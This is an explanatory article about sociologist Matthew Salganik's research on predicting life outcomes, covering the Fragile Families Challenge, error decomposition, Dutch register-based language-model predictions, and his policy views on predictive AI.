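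Private donors paid for some of the center's work. The Huo Family Foundation reported grants of $5,815,000 to CITP in its 2022 interview *In Conversation With… Professor Matthew Salganik*. Salganik told the foundation that such money lets researchers study subjects before their importance is obvious, as CITP's had done with Bitcoin.

Salganik stepped down in mid-2022. Prateek Mittal, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, followed him as interim director, as CITP's *Professor Prateek Mittal Brings a Record of Producing Research with Societal Impact* (2022) announced. Narayanan became director in July 2023. Some outdated reference pages still list Salganik as the director.

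### AI policy and standards

Most of Salganik's work on AI policy came after he left the post. In June 2023 the Institute for Advanced Study's working group on AI sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The agency had asked for advice on AI accountability, including how audits and other checks can show whether an AI system works as its developer claims. In March 2024 the group sent the agency recommendations on powerful AI models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are widely available. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Salganik shared both comments on his homepage, but they are joint work and do not show what he would have recommended alone.

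That month he also invited nominations for the first Princeton AI Policy Precepts, a free, nonpartisan program in Washington for staff from congressional offices and federal agencies. The program covered the concepts, opportunities and risks of AI. Its instructors were Salganik, Narayanan and Kshirsagar.

In May 2024 he and 18 co-authors published REFORMS, a set of recommendations for scientists who use machine learning. Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan led the group. REFORMS includes a checklist of 32 questions, with guidelines for answering them, on topics such as data quality, reproducibility and how far a result applies beyond the data studied. Some of the questions cover leakage, an error in which information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it would be on new cases. The checklist, though it cannot guarantee that a study is sound,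 can make such errors easier for authors and readers to notice.

Salganik advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts forecast AI's effects, particularly on science, the economy and society. His advisory role does not mean that he agrees with their forecasts.

Salganik told Mathematica in an interview that taking a standard predictive model from a textbook and using it in a government agency sounded like "a recipe for disaster". In his view, the worst problems often lie in what surrounds a model, not in the model itself, and machine learning textbooks traditionally leave out questions of fairness and unequal effects. To guard against bias, he wants people from diverse backgrounds to design AI systems for areas such as criminal justice and child protection.

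In 2020 he told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs that such algorithms might be quite beneficial in some settings with the right safeguards, and that researchers have to find out which settings and which safeguards. He told the Huo Family Foundation that as a scientist he loves to see that something is predictable, but that he does not think it would necessarily be good news if people's lives were.

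## How well can life outcomes be predicted, according to his research?

In most of the tests Salganik has run or joined, researchers could not predict life outcomes very well. Even with thousands of facts about a child's first nine years, they could predict little about the child's life at 15, and complex machine learning usually did only slightly better than a simple model. These results reflect the particular data and methods used and do not prove that lives will stay unpredictable. Salganik has since spent much of his time studying why the predictions failed and whether the failure was avoidable.

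### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 1998 the sociologists Sara McLanahan of Princeton and Irwin Garfinkel of Columbia started the Fragile Families study, which follows children born in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers visited or called the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. When the age-15 data had been collected but not yet released, Salganik, McLanahan and two doctoral students, Ian Lundberg and Alex Kindel, saw that they could ask other researchers to predict it. Salganik took the idea from machine learning contests such as the Netflix Prize, Ananthaswamy writes in *The Book of Life*, an article for Princeton's AI lab.

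In such a contest, everyone uses the same data to predict the same outcomes and is scored the same way on cases they have not seen. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in a 2020 interview that he did not simply make the predictions himself because, if he had failed alone, people could have said that "maybe Matt is not very good at machine learning".

The Fragile Families Challenge ran from March to August 2017. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. They also received six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. These were the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, the household's material hardship and whether it faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

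The organizers reported accuracy as R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families used for training. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

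*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best R² was about 0.2 for GPA and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The R² for GPA was 0.19, which means the winning model's typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time.

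The organizers also built a simple benchmark model for comparison. It used four variables that an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best submissions beat it only slightly, and many did worse. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he was "really, really surprised" and that he must have thought machine learning was somehow magic.

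R² can make predictions of rare events look worse than they are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² scores for different outcomes are hard to compare because 21% of caregivers in the training data had been laid off and 23% had taken job training, but only 6% of households had faced eviction. Suppose a model correctly sorts families into two equal groups, one with a 2% risk of eviction and the other with a 10% risk. Its R² would be only about 0.03, though one group's risk is five times the other's. The Challenge showed that nobody could say with confidence which families would face eviction, but a model with a low R² might still be useful to a city with a small budget for rent assistance.

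Salganik doubted that better methods would have produced better predictions. The teams had tried neural networks, many kinds of regression, and combinations of models, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The predictions mostly failed for the same children, those with unusually high or low grades. He also told Maffeo and Rudin he doubted that "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a huge difference. He was less sure whether data on more families would help, saying "if we had a million times more families, who knows?"

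### Two kinds of error

Salganik and 15 other researchers went back to 40 of the families to look for what the data had missed. They mainly chose children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and held 114 interviews with 73 people. The lead interviewers did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues describe a boy they call Charles, whose predicted GPA was 3.15 but who reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. A survey at age 9 could not have recorded these later events.

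Other facts were available by age 9, but the survey missed them or measured them crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school every morning when her mother was unreliable. Hennessey, who did much worse than predicted, had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four possible answers, but it did not show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out.

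Reasons for bad grades are easy to find in hindsight, and 40 families are too few to show how much each kind of cause matters. Salganik had hoped to find what he called the "dark matter", but the interviews did not identify a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

Instead, the researchers used a way to split prediction error in two. *Irreducible error* is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* is how far a model's prediction is from the true average for those people. If $X$ is everything the data record about a person, $Y$ is the outcome, and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction, then

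$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

If a group of children have identical data, but half have a GPA of 2 and half a GPA of 4, the best prediction for all of them is 3. That prediction is wrong by one point for each child, so the irreducible error is 1 squared, or 1. A model that predicts 2.5 adds a learning error of 0.5 squared, or 0.25, for a total of 1.25.

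Irreducible error is error that no model can reduce using the same data to predict the same outcome, but researchers can reduce it by collecting better data. A question about helpful neighbors, for example, might have distinguished Lola from children whose data otherwise matched hers.

Researchers can see the total error, but to divide it they would need to know the true average for each group of identical people. The Challenge had no such groups. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived. Salganik told Ananthaswamy that his team could not tell which kind of error was larger "because we don't know how to measure one of them". Lundberg and colleagues note that both can be estimated in at least some settings. This should be easier with few variables and very many people.

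The split also shows that the effect of more data depends on whether it adds families or variables. Adding families reduces learning error but doesn't change irreducible error. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but learning error may grow because the model has more to estimate from the same number of families. A model with only 1,000 variables and every pairing of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge had data from 2,121 families for estimating them.

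### A test of 484 outcomes

The Challenge's six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues reported an attempt to predict 484 outcomes for the same families when the children were 15, again using data up to age 9. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another, so that the selection wouldn't inflate its score. For the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, their accuracy was close to that of the Challenge's winners.

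The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The best R², 0.63, was for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent.

The researchers then measured skill, which is how much the winning model's R² exceeds the benchmark's. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a complicated forecast should at least beat the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Their benchmark used only one variable, the one most closely related to the outcome in the training data. Median skill was 0.01. Some of the more predictable outcomes show how much it varied:

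| Outcome at age 15 | Winning model's R² | One-variable R² | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Height, from multiple measures | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Body mass index, measured at home | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Waist size | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |

Height seems to be a success for machine learning. The benchmark model used only the child's sex and had an R² of 0.33, while the winning model reached 0.62. But when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the benchmark, it also reached 0.62. The complex procedure was therefore no more accurate than a simple model based on the obvious expectation that tall children tend to stay tall. High skill relative to a simple benchmark can mean just that the benchmark was poor.

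Outcomes about parents alone were easier to predict than outcomes about the teenager alone, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. Scales that combined several questions were also easier to predict than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), probably because random noise in individual answers partly cancels out. This suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from measurement rather than from people's lives.

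The results so far come from only 2,121 families, half of the sample. The researchers are keeping the other half untouched until after peer review, when they will run the final procedure on it as a check. They used standard methods much like those in the Challenge and did not test newer ones. One newer method is TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables of data, which might do better with small samples. Another is a language model whose earlier training already includes some information about how lives usually go. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained one with 24 billion parameters on survey histories written as text. How such methods would do on the 484 outcomes is unknown.

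The results also do not transfer directly to government agencies, which often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years. Shorter forecasts are probably easier, but agencies have to apply patterns from past cases to new ones after conditions have changed, which the researchers did not have to do.

### The book of life

Salganik could not get a million times more families in the American study, but the Netherlands has government records on its whole population. These records come from many agencies and are not easy to combine. For example, one file has a row for every job in every month, and another has a row for every period someone spent in a household.

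Most prediction methods need a single table with one row per person, and reducing a life to one row loses a lot of information. For example, a ready-made table for the Dutch data listed each person's type of household at the end of 2019 and 2020 but left out all earlier moves, separations and new partners.

In *The Book of Life approach* (2025), Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues instead write the records out as text. The name comes from Halbert Dunn, an American statistician who wrote in 1946 that each person creates a "Book of Life" whose pages are scattered across different offices. A researcher first chooses which records to include, whether to add other people such as housemates, and how to order and word the entries. Software then collects the records and translates their codes, so "Gbageslacht: 1" becomes "Sex at birth: Male", and a row of household codes can become a sentence saying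 that Johan lived with Mary and Anne from January 2019 to May 2020. A book can also contain short books about the other people in it.

The team, which included Salganik, wrote about 100 million books, in many versions, on some 4 million people. Each book was only about three pages long because longer ones would have taken too much computing power to analyze.

The researchers then trained a language model on the books to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They chose Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, because the data could not leave the secure computers of Statistics Netherlands and commercial models run on a company's servers. They trained it on data from about 4.1 million people and tested it on other people.

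The language model, named Cruijff, beat a simple model that used only age and sex, but not a better conventional model, according to Ananthaswamy. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues report that Cruijff improved when the short books also included predictions from a conventional model. So the conventional model had picked up something that was missing from the books or that Cruijff had not extracted from them.

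This was a first attempt with a small model from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. It shows that the approach works but gives little indication of how far it could go. Salganik wants to try larger models and longer books, and eventually to have a model write out the rest of a person's life. "If it still doesn't work, I think that's very interesting," he told Ananthaswamy, and he said the same about it working.

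### How close are predictions to the limit?

Cruijff grew out of a contest that researchers at the University of Groningen and ODISSEI organized. The contest's 147 participants used either a survey or the government registers to predict who would have a child within three years. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, published the results in September 2026 in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*.

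The organizers scored the models with F1, which is higher when a model finds more of the people who had a child and wrongly picks fewer others. A perfect score is 1, but F1 is not comparable with R². The best model reached 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the registers. The register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of those it picked had one. A language model trained on life histories written as text scored 0.57, slightly below the winning conventional model.

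The survey's training data had known outcomes for only 987 people, compared with about 4 million in the registers. The survey model scored higher partly because a larger share of the people in its data had children, which makes a high F1 easier to get. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had smaller errors. It did better because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A model using only those answers scored 0.64.

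Training on more people would probably not have helped much. The register model barely improved after its first 100,000 training cases, though a different kind of model might benefit more from the rest.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurately anyone could predict who will have a child. Two couples of the same age who both want a baby may conceive in different months, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. The researchers simulated these chance events in a population where births otherwise depended only on age, partnership and intentions. Even a model with perfect data on all three could reach an F1 score of only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 on the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

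The best models fell well short of that ceiling, so their scores don't show the limit of prediction. The true ceiling may be lower, because chance also affects jobs and relationships, or higher, if biologists learn to predict some of what the simulation treats as luck.

Other researchers have reported more success with registers. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues presented life2vec, a model that processes Danish records as a sequence of events written in a symbolic language made for the purpose. They reported that it predicted early death, among other outcomes, much better than existing models. That margin is evidence of skill, but the predictions could still be inaccurate. In the Dutch contest, a version of life2vec scored 0.57 on births, no better than the language model. The two findings are compatible because death and birth are different outcomes, and the Dutch organizers withheld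 records of medical treatment and prescriptions, which probably matter more for predicting deaths.

### His views on predictive AI

Salganik and Narayanan first taught their Limits to Prediction seminar in fall 2020, mostly to graduate students in computer science and sociology. Salganik told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs that the seminar was a response to a belief, held in parts of computer science and policy, that "with enough data and the right algorithms, everything becomes predictable". The students read about life trajectories, computer vision, weather and armed conflict, and asked what limits prediction in each.

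He has mixed feelings about whether life outcomes should be predictable. "It's hard to know what you want!" he told the Huo Family Foundation. Accurate predictions could help agencies find families who need support. But if a child's circumstances at 9 largely determined their life at 15, that would be a sign of a rigid society. He told Ananthaswamy that he could accept poor predictions "if we could explain why".

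Salganik has argued for testing predictive models in criminal justice and child protection rather than banning them outright. He told Maffeo and Rudin that his main lesson for policymakers was that "machine learning is not magic". In the 2020 paper, he and his co-authors advised policymakers to ask whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose, whether it beats simple models and human experts, and whether any gain is worth the extra cost. Complex models are also hard to check. After the Challenge, his team often could not reproduce participants' published results, even with their code and data. He suggested that governments could refuse to buy systems that had not passed a fairness audit or a contest like the Challenge.

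A model that predicts poorly may still improve on judges and social workers, who also make predictions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40% without increasing crime. They advise officials to focus less on accuracy than on whether better predictions lead to better outcomes.

In their 2026 study of 484 outcomes, Salganik and his co-authors wrote that their findings "should not be interpreted as supporting or opposing" predictive models in particular policy areas. They did not try to predict answers to two questions about whether the teenagers had ever liked a girl or a boy as more than a friend, because models that predict sexual orientation could harm many people and they could foresee no benefit.
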